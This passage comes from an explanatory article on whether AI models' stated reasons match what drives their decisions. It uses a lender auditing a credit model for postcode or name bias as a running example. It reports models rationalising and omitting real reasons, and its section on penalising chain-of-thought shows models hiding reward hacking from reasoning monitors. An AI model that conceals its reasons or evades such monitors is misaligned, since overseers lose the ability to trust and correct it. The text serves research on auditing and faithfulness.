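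Each argument might persuade someone who saw only one of the conversations. Together, they suggest that the model was biased towards answering "no" and produced an argument to fit. In other cases, models changed the facts instead, for example by giving the same film two different release dates.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested 4,834 pairs of questions, with ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

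- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to all questions of that type leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points.
- It did worse on the question whose correct answer went against that leaning.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking | 1.84% |
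| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 0.04% |

The last figure comes from only two pairs. It doesn't necessarily contradict Chen and colleagues' finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to disclose 75% of the hints that changed its answers, because the two rates measure different things.

One difference is the denominator. Suppose a hint changes 200 of 1,000 answers and the model mentions it in 50 of those cases. The model has concealed the hint in the other 150, which is 75% of the answers the hint changed but only 15% of all answers. Arcuschin and colleagues divided by all their pairs, including the great majority in which the model may have had no bias to conceal. Their rate therefore depends on both how often a bias affects the answers and how often the model hides it.

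The paired questions also miss many biases. A model that always judges the more famous river to be longer will answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. Those answers are consistent, so the model can pass without ever mentioning fame. The conditions for counting a pair are also strict. If a model is right nine times out of ten on one question and five times out of ten on the other, the pair isn't counted, because the difference is 40 points and the minimum is 50.

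On the other hand, some of the pairs that did count may not be cases of rationalisation. Changing the order of a question might change which facts the model recalls, and the model might then reason honestly from them. Arcuschin and colleagues consider this less likely, partly because they could detect some of the leaning in the models' internal activations before the reasoning began. But they say they have not settled whether the conclusion or the argument came first.

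For the lender, the disclosure rate estimates how likely an explanation is to mention postcode if postcode affected the decision. The rate for contradictory pairs is closer to an estimate of how often the lender will catch the model arguing both sides. A model can have a low rate of contradictions and also a low rate of disclosure, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

### Judges who do not mention sympathy

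People also leave out reasons that influenced them. In an experiment published in 2016, Spamann and Klöhn gave 31 US federal judges an appeal based on a real war crimes case. The defendant had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and the legal question was whether he could be guilty without having specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

The researchers varied the precedent, which was legally relevant, and the defendant's character, which was supposed to be irrelevant. Some judges read a precedent that supported the conviction, and others read one that supported reversing it. Some read about a defendant who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, and others read about one who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

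The judges upheld the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant significantly more often. The precedent had no significant effect on their decisions, yet in their short written explanations 61% of them cited precedent and none mentioned sympathy.

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) gave the same case to GPT-4o 100 times. GPT-4o followed the precedent to a significant extent, and the defendant's character had no significant effect on its decisions. When the precedent supported convicting the sympathetic defendant, it upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, compared with about 40% of the judges. It cited precedent in 99% of its explanations and, like the judges, never mentioned sympathy.

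GPT-4o's explanations were therefore more faithful than the judges' in this respect, but nobody could have learned that by reading them, because both sets cited legal grounds and omitted sympathy. Only varying the defendant's character revealed that sympathy had influenced the judges' decisions but not GPT-4o's.

The difference disappeared when Posner and Saran changed the task slightly, asking GPT-4o to act as a legal scholar and assess whether the trial court had decided correctly. The defendant's character now had a significant effect on its verdicts, but its explanations still did not mention sympathy. The same model can give faithful explanations in one role and unfaithful ones in another, and readers cannot tell them apart from the wording.

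Newer models gave mixed results. The defendant's character influenced Llama 4 Scout and, at one of two settings, GPT-4.1, but not Gemini 3 Pro. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the cues because it received summaries of the longest documents. That explanation is doubtful because the details about the defendant's character appeared only in the statement of facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

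The comparison with people has limits. The experiment included only 31 judges, each of whom saw one version of the case, so it can't identify any particular judge who was swayed by sympathy. A judge might also think that remorse is evidence of what the defendant intended at the time. And judges learn to write opinions that justify a decision in law rather than describe what moved them. Language models learn from huge numbers of such texts. Posner and Saran point out that training a model on published opinions would be unlikely to teach it to consider sympathy, because the opinions leave it out. If a model did learn to decide as the judges do, it would presumably also learn to explain itself as they do.

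### Punishing the admission

A developer who penalises a model for stating a forbidden reason in its chain of thought rewards it for leaving that reason out, whether or not the model stops acting on it.

Suppose a model can solve a coding task honestly for an average reward of 0.6, or exploit a flaw in the grading (reward hacking) for a reward of 1. The developer subtracts 0.5 whenever the model's reasoning mentions reward hacking.

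| Behaviour | Reward for the result | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Hacking, mentioned in the reasoning | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hacking, not mentioned | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the penalty, honest work gets a higher reward than open hacking, as the developer intended. But silent hacking gets the highest reward, so if the model ever hacks without mentioning it, training will strengthen that behaviour.

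Google observed something similar in a small training run that was not part of any released model. It used the run to estimate what happens when training puts pressure on the chain of thought (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

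Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80.

Google compared this with a similar run that hid the model's reasoning from the training process. In that run, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in the original run. It is weaker evidence that the pressure also caused the 26% rise in signs of hacking, because a model may discover more hacks as training goes on even without that pressure. The result also comes from a single pair of small runs, so the exact figures might differ in another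 model.

Even when training leaves the chain of thought alone, a model may not disclose the reasons it acted on. Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where they could earn rewards by exploiting hints, and the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. By contrast, the model in Google's run mentioned almost nine in ten of its hacks at the start. One possible reason for the difference is that a model has to work out how to hack a coding task, whereas a hint can give it the answer directly.

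Models also differ in how well they can control what they write while reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, scores higher than all current models on CoTControl, a benchmark of this ability. The benchmark did not exist when Google released the model, so nobody knew this at the time. A model with this ability might be able to keep a reason out of its chain of thought even when the task requires some reasoning.

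The lender should therefore avoid training its model on whether its explanations mention postcode. If the explanations reveal that postcode affects the decisions, the lender can correct the decisions themselves, then use the explanations as one check on whether the correction worked. It could not use them this way if it had trained the model to leave postcode out of them.

### Training a model to explain itself

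Another approach is to reward accurate explanations, whatever they reveal. The counterfactual test can show which explanations are accurate. If removing a hint changes the model's answer from A to B, then the explanation "without the hint, I would have answered B" is accurate.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained models in this way. They started with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and tested it with and without a cue. Then they trained it to answer questions of the form "If the cue were removed, how would the assistant's answer change?" They used three tasks, with a separate model for each:

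- multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer
- moral judgements of people's behaviour, with a system prompt that could make the model more flattering
- requests that the model might refuse, depending on the role of the user

Training a model to explain its behaviour can also change that behaviour, which makes the explanations out of date. Guo and colleagues therefore minimised a combination of two errors:

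Loss = error in the explanations + λ · change in the model's ordinary answers

The number λ sets how strongly training discourages the model from changing its original answers, but some answers still changed. For example, the original model might have answered A with a hint and B without it, while the trained model answered B both times. The explanation in the training data, that removing the hint would change the answer to B, would then be wrong about the trained model.

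Surprisingly, the trained models tended to describe their own current behaviour. Where the old explanation and the new behaviour disagreed, the models' explanations matched the new behaviour in 79% of cases for the multiple-choice questions, 82% for the moral judgements and 63% for the refusals. This effect disappeared when λ was zero and the models' behaviour drifted further. These matches are evidence that the models had learned something about how their answers depend on the cue, rather than memorising the explanations they had seen.

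Guo and colleagues then tested whether a model could explain behaviour it had not been trained to explain. While training it to explain its answers to ordinary multiple-choice questions, they also taught it answers to nonsense questions full of invented words, which it could not have known beforehand. The model's explanations of its behaviour on these nonsense questions were 90.5% accurate. On new nonsense questions, for which it had seen neither answers nor explanations, they were 79.8% accurate.

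A model trained only on ordinary questions predicted the other model's behaviour on the nonsense questions no better than chance. Without explanation training, the original model was only 14% to 18% accurate on the three main tasks, even with a few examples in its prompt.

The 79.8% figure needs careful reading because the model generally followed the hint on the new nonsense questions, so it could often guess that removing the hint would change its answer. Naming the arbitrary answer it would have given instead was harder, but the model usually did so correctly.

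In other trials, the researchers mixed explanation training with data that changed the model's existing behaviour, such as warm, sympathetic conversations that made it more sycophantic. The model's explanations tracked these changes too. If this held for a lender's model, the lender could update it and then ask whether postcode affected its decisions more than before, without preparing new explanations to train it on.

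However, someone still has to name the cue, because a model that can accurately say whether removing the postcode would change its answer may not volunteer that the postcode was the reason. Each model was also trained and tested on only one type of cue. The method needs behaviour that varies, since a model that refuses almost every harmful request, whatever the user's role, can score well by always predicting that its answer would stay the same. Guo and colleagues also do not know whether such explanations would remain accurate in a model that had learned to deceive.

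Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tried to broaden the training. They looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary tasks instead of planting hints, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a function in 26 of 30 runs when its inputs were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b".

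Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour. The models got better at this on prompts from a different source, and also on planted hints, which the training had not included. This improvement was wider than in earlier work. The paper cites a method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 on more general questions.

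Training models to give open-ended explanations of their behaviour has so far worked less well, and less consistently, than training them to answer specific questions about their reasons. Lenders need open-ended explanations most, because these could reveal a cause that nobody had thought to ask about.

### What is a stated reason evidence of?

When a model cites a factor, that is stronger evidence that the factor influenced its decision than leaving the factor out is evidence that it didn't. Suppose postcode influenced 100 of a lender's 1,000 refusals. The lender's model cites postcode in some of those 100 cases, and wrongly cites it in 1% of the other 900. The table shows what the lender can infer from one explanation, using roughly the lowest and highest disclosure rates that Young found.

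| Disclosure rate | Chance that postcode mattered if the model cites it | Chance if the model does not cite it |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 82% | 6.3% |
| 90% | 91% | 1.1% |

Before reading the explanation, the lender would estimate a 10% chance that the model used postcode. With the lower disclosure rate, that chance rises to 82% if the explanation mentions postcode, but falls only to 6.3% if it doesn't. The lender can therefore use explanations to choose which refusals to investigate, but it should not conclude that the model ignored postcode just because the explanation doesn't mention it. If training had taught the model never to cite postcode, the chance would stay at 10% after every explanation, and the explanations would not help the lender choose.

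Young's rates come from exam questions and may not apply to postcodes. A lender can estimate its own rate by changing the postcode on a sample of applications and counting how often the model mentions the postcode in the cases where the decision changes. Researchers are also developing ways to search for influences that models don't mention and that nobody has listed in advance.

*RFEval* (2026) put faulty reasoning into models' chains of thought and checked whether their answers followed from it. After accounting for differences between models and tasks, it found no reliable relationship between a model's accuracy and how faithfully its answers followed its reasoning, so measuring accuracy is not a substitute for such a test.

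A chain of thought is the strongest evidence of a model's reasons when the model could not have reached its answer without writing out the steps, and when training has not rewarded or penalised what the steps mention. A model may need written steps for a difficult calculation of an applicant's future income, but it does not need them for a quick judgement that she seems unreliable.

An explanation given after the decision is strongest when it makes a checkable prediction. If the explanation is that the model refused an applicant because of two missed payments and would otherwise have approved her, the lender can remove the missed payments and run the application again. An approval would confirm that the missed payments were one reason the model acted on. It would not rule out postcode as another, because the model might have approved an applicant from the north with the same two missed payments.

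## What can changing inputs and inspecting internals reveal about a model's reasons?

A lender that doesn't trust its model's explanations can instead run the counterfactual test on many applications, or examine the numbers the model calculates in reaching its decision.

### Paired applications

Economists developed this kind of experiment to test human employers. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs under names common among either White or Black Americans. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* recounts that the CVs with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. In a later study, researchers sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and found a gap of 1.6 points.

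*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* used the same design with language models. The researchers took 6,006 real job postings and created four pairs of candidates for each. The candidates in each pair differed only in name. The models answered "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a telephone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs, favouring the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443. This is a gap of 2.12 percentage points across all pairs.

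McNemar's test measures whether such an imbalance could be due to chance. If *b* pairs favour one group and *c* pairs favour the other,

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

If names made no systematic difference, χ² would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it is 509² / 1,396, or about 186.

A model can have a gap of zero and still respond to names. If 700 pairs favoured the White name and 700 the Black name, the gap would be zero, but the name would have changed the decision in 1,400 pairs. Every newer model in the study, including four with no significant racial gap, gave different answers in at least 547 pairs. A lender that forbids any use of names should therefore count all the changed decisions. Some of these changes may be random, because a model can occasionally answer the same prompt differently even at its most predictable setting. The lender can estimate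 how many by submitting the same applications twice.

Swapping names isolates the effect of the names, which is not quite the effect of race or sex, because a name can also suggest age, religion or social class. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave older models the same CVs with male and female names, then with neutral names followed by pronouns such as "(she/her)". In two of the models, the pay gap between men and women was about twice as large with pronouns as with male and female names.

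Results also depend on what the model is asked. Most of these models rated women as more qualified and were more likely to hire them, but recommended paying them less. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Vohra and Ravikiran of hiring, lending and medical triage, in which applications differed only by name. None of their 36 preplanned comparisons was significant after they corrected for multiple testing. Asking a model to rank applicants instead of rating them made about as much difference as the applicants' apparent demographic group.

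A name swap also leaves every other clue in place, such as the colleges in Karvonen and Marks's CVs without names. Both versions contain the same clue, so the swap may reveal nothing.

### Searching for factors nobody listed

An ordinary audit covers only the factors that the auditor thinks of. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for factors that change a model's decisions without appearing as reasons in its chain of thought. Their method has five steps:

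1. **Propose concepts.** A program sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones and selects three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications, but not the tested model's answers, and suggests concepts that might affect the decision.
2. **Write two versions.** A language model rewrites applications to make a concept more prominent in one version and remove it from the other. Another model rejects concepts whose rewrites change too much else. This check removed 42% of the candidates.
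3. **Drop openly used concepts.** The method discards a concept if the tested model cites it as a justification in more than 30% of its answers to the original applications.
4. **Compare decisions.** The tested model decides on both versions, and McNemar's test measures the imbalance. Testing starts with about 200 applications and doubles at each stage, stopping early if the evidence is very strong or a significant result has become very unlikely.
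5. **Check the reasoning again.** The method also discards a concept if the model cites it in more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

At the usual 5% significance threshold, testing 40 irrelevant concepts would produce two false alarms on average. The researchers therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of concepts tested. Suppose that mentioning a hobby leads a model to approve 100 loans it would otherwise refuse, and to refuse 60 it would otherwise approve. Then χ² is 39² / 160, or 9.5, and a value at least that large would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time. That would be significant if the hobby were the only concept tested, but with 40 concepts the threshold is 0.125%, so the result isn't significant.

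Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

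The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. The table shows the effects that the models mostly left unmentioned.

| Task | Favoured applicants | Models affected | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | 5 | 2.8 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | People with Black-sounding names | 5 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish speakers | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Women | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
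| Loans | Proficient English speakers | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Loans | People who write formally | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Loans | Ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Loans | Religious minorities | 1 | 3.7 |
| Admissions | Women | 3 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| Admissions | Ethnic minorities | 4 | 2.6 to 5.8 |

About a third of the effects had 95% confidence intervals that included zero, so the exact sizes are uncertain. The direction is better supported, because every gender effect favoured women and every race effect favoured minorities.

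The findings about English and formal writing are especially useful to a lender, because an audit limited to race and sex would have missed them. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect and leave the user to decide which are legitimate. English proficiency is a doubtful reason to refuse a loan, since it can be a proxy for national origin.

To test the method, the researchers instructed a model to favour or penalise particular concepts, either secretly or openly. The method found 85% of the secret biases and correctly excluded all the open ones, for an overall accuracy of 92.5%.

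The 30% threshold can still hide omitted reasons. If a model cites religion in 35% of the decisions that religion changed, the method discards the concept, even though the model didn't mention it in the other 65%. A lender that must tell each refused applicant the actual reasons would need to know about those cases.

A model also counts as citing a concept when it mentions the concept only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast often noted demographic details and called them irrelevant to the loan. Such remarks can keep a concept off the list of hidden biases even if it changed the model's decisions, so a short list is weak evidence that a model ignores race and sex.

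### When either of two reasons is enough

Suppose the lender's model refuses everyone with a low income and also everyone with a disfavoured name.

| Income | Name | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Favoured | Approve |
| Adequate | Disfavoured | Refuse |
| Low | Favoured | Refuse |
| Low | Disfavoured | Refuse |

Suppose an applicant has a low income and a disfavoured name, and the model would refuse her for either. If an auditor changes only one, the model still refuses her because of the other. Changing one factor at a time therefore suggests that neither matters, even though the model would approve her if both changed. The but-for test in US law has the same weakness.

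*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) measures influence by removing one piece of information from a prompt and sampling four new answers. It acknowledges that this measures whether the answer depends on the information, so information that merely reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway counts as having no influence.

The auditor can detect the use of names by testing applicants with adequate incomes, but the number of decisions that change depends on which files the auditor chooses. Swapping names changes 100 decisions if 900 of 1,000 test applicants have low incomes, and none if all 1,000 do.

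Probabilities can reveal an influence that decisions hide. In another model, the log odds of refusal might start at −2, with a low income and a disfavoured name each adding 4. An applicant with both would then have a 99.8% probability of refusal. Changing the name would lower that to 88%, so refusal would still be the likely decision. In a model that applied the two strict rules in the table, changing the name would not affect the probability.

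### Biased decisions and biased models

Testing every combination of factors quickly becomes impractical. In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) instead find each decision's sufficient reasons from a logical formula that gives the same decision as the model for every possible input. A sufficient reason is a set of facts about the applicant that guarantees the decision regardless of the other facts, but would not if any fact in the set were removed. For the applicant with a low income and a disfavoured name, her income and her name are each a sufficient reason for the refusal.

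Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features would reverse it. They call a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, biased if it would make a biased decision about anyone. They prove two results:

- A decision is biased exactly when *every* sufficient reason for it includes a protected feature.
- A classifier is biased exactly when *some* sufficient reason for one of its decisions includes a protected feature.

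In one example, a college's classifier admits Robin and Scott. Both passed the entrance exam, have good grades and work experience, and come from a rich hometown, which is the protected feature. They differ only in that Robin is applying for the first time and Scott has applied before.

| Sufficient reasons for admitting Robin | Sufficient reasons for admitting Scott |
|---|---|
| Exam, first application, good grades | Exam, earlier application, rich hometown |
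| Exam, first application, work experience | Exam, good grades, rich hometown |
| Exam, good grades, rich hometown | Exam, work experience, rich hometown |
| Exam, work experience, rich hometown | Good grades, work experience, rich hometown |
| Good grades, work experience, rich hometown | |

Three of Robin's five sufficient reasons include the hometown. Either of the other two would be enough to admit Robin from any town, so the decision is not biased. All four of Scott's sufficient reasons include the hometown, and the classifier would have rejected him if he had come from another town.

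The decision about Robin is unbiased, but it still proves that the classifier is biased. Passing the exam, having good grades and coming from a rich hometown guarantee admission, but passing the exam and having good grades alone do not. Hometown must therefore decide the outcome for some applicants who pass the exam and have good grades, including Scott.

The lender's refusal of the low-income applicant is likewise unbiased, because her income was enough on its own for the model to refuse her. But the model is biased, because her name was also enough, and it will refuse other people because of their names.

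A single decision does not always reveal this. April is like Robin except that she doesn't come from a rich hometown. Neither of the two sufficient reasons for admitting her includes her hometown, so an auditor who examined only her case would find nothing wrong.

A proxy can also hide a protected attribute from an auditor. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, remove facts that are redundant because some combinations can't occur. If everyone who is pregnant is a woman, the reason "pregnant and a woman" becomes just "pregnant". An auditor checking whether the shorter reason mentions sex would find that it doesn't, and would need to mark pregnancy as protected too.

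*Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (Darwiche, 2020) describes a neural network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones with 98.74% accuracy. For one picture, three white pixels out of 256 were enough to guarantee the answer "zero". A language model that reads applicants' letters has no fixed list of yes-or-no features from which to build the logical formula this analysis needs. An auditor can still use the idea by varying the permitted grounds as well as the applicant's name.

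### Is the information there, and does the model use it?

Two models can have the same sufficient reasons for every decision and still work differently. One might check an applicant's income first and stop if it is low, while the other checks the name first. Only the second would use the name of an applicant with a low income. Because both would make the same decision about every applicant, an auditor could tell them apart only by inspecting their internals.

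One tool for this is a probe, a simple model trained to predict a fact from another model's activations. If a probe can predict applicants' race, the lender's model contains information about race, but it might not use that information. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) therefore classifies probing results as evidence of association.

An auditor has to change the information to find out whether the model uses it. In activation patching, the auditor runs the model on two versions of an application, copies some activations from one run into the other and checks whether the decision changes. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) used patching to study how a suggestion in a prompt affects a model's reasoning. They found that activations at the question and at some filler words carried much of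 the suggestion's influence. Changing those activations could alter the model's justification or even its answer.

Interventions can mislead too. Hornischer and Leitgeb altered the 20 neurons that counted most strongly against a digit in their digit-recognition network. For nine of the ten digits, the network then failed to recognise the digit every time. When they altered the neurons that counted in favour of a digit to make the network classify other pictures as that digit, they succeeded only about 60% of the time for seven digits. An intervention that produces a specific predicted answer is stronger evidence than one that only disrupts the original answer, because general damage to the network might also disrupt it.

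An intervention can also make a model use information that it normally ignores. Tripathy and Buckmann reversed mortgage decisions by strengthening the signal for race. This revealed a risk that race could change the model's decisions, but it didn't show that race had decided the ordinary cases. Copying activations from a real mortgage application is less likely to cause this problem than amplifying a signal beyond its usual range.

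### Translating activations into English

Probing and patching require an auditor to choose what to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended method developed at Anthropic. The method trains two copies of the model being studied. One learns to describe an activation in English, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a closer reconstruction.

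For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this score compares lists of numbers, so it doesn't measure how many of the descriptions' claims are true. The descriptions usually get the theme right but can invent details, such as naming a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that such false claims did not become less common with training.

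Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked some descriptions in other ways. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyming couplet, the description suggested that the model planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

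In another case, an early version of the model answered an English message in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in other languages.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested twelve models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The autoencoder descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of the positions examined. Models with different secret words produced different descriptions of the same text, so the descriptions were not just paraphrases of what the models had read.

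None of these tests directly measures whether a description gives the reason for a decision. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) comes closer, using two small open models. Some prompts contain a planted hint that changes the model's answer. In control prompts, the hint suggests the answer the model would give without it. Someone who saw only the prompts with hints could not tell these cases apart, because the model gives the suggested answer in both.

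A probe could detect from the activations whether the hint had caused the answer. But the English descriptions never mentioned the hint, and language models that read them recovered little of this information. The descriptions were also of little help on an easier task, picking out a true account of a conversation from among accounts with one or two false details. Reading a description closed only 12% of the gap between uninformed and perfect performance for one model and about 25% for the other, compared with more than 90% for reading the conversation.

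A targeted probe is therefore currently better than an open-ended description for determining whether a factor caused an answer. Descriptions are more useful for suggesting what to test, although larger models might produce better ones.

Even the probe has the problem of two sufficient causes. Denamganaï counted the hint as making no difference in the control prompts, but the model might still have copied the hint instead of working out the answer. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because its correct labels come from a counterfactual test.

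### What an auditor could claim

The table shows what an auditor could conclude about the lender's model from each kind of result.

| Result | What the auditor could claim | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses an applicant under either name | Her original name was not necessary for the refusal | Her name might have been enough by itself |
| Swapping names on thousands of applications changes almost no decisions | Names rarely decide the outcome for applicants like these | The model might use other clues to race, or use names with other applicants |
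| An automated search finds no hidden factor | No tested concept had a clear effect that the model mostly left unmentioned | The search might have missed a concept, a small effect or one that the model mentions and dismisses |
| Names change no decisions even when income and repayment history vary too | Names do not decide the outcome in any tested combination | Names might matter in an untested combination |
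| A probe predicts race from the activations | The model contains information about race | The model might not use it |
| Patching activations between two versions changes the decision | Something in those activations affects the decision | They might contain other information besides race |
| An English description of the activations mentions race | Race is worth testing as a possible reason | The description might be false, and one that omits race proves little |

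The auditor can quantify some of these claims. If swapping names changes no decisions in 3,000 randomly chosen applications, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would change fewer than about 0.1% of decisions among similar applicants. The auditor should run a separate test on applicants close to the cut-off, where even a small influence can change the decision.
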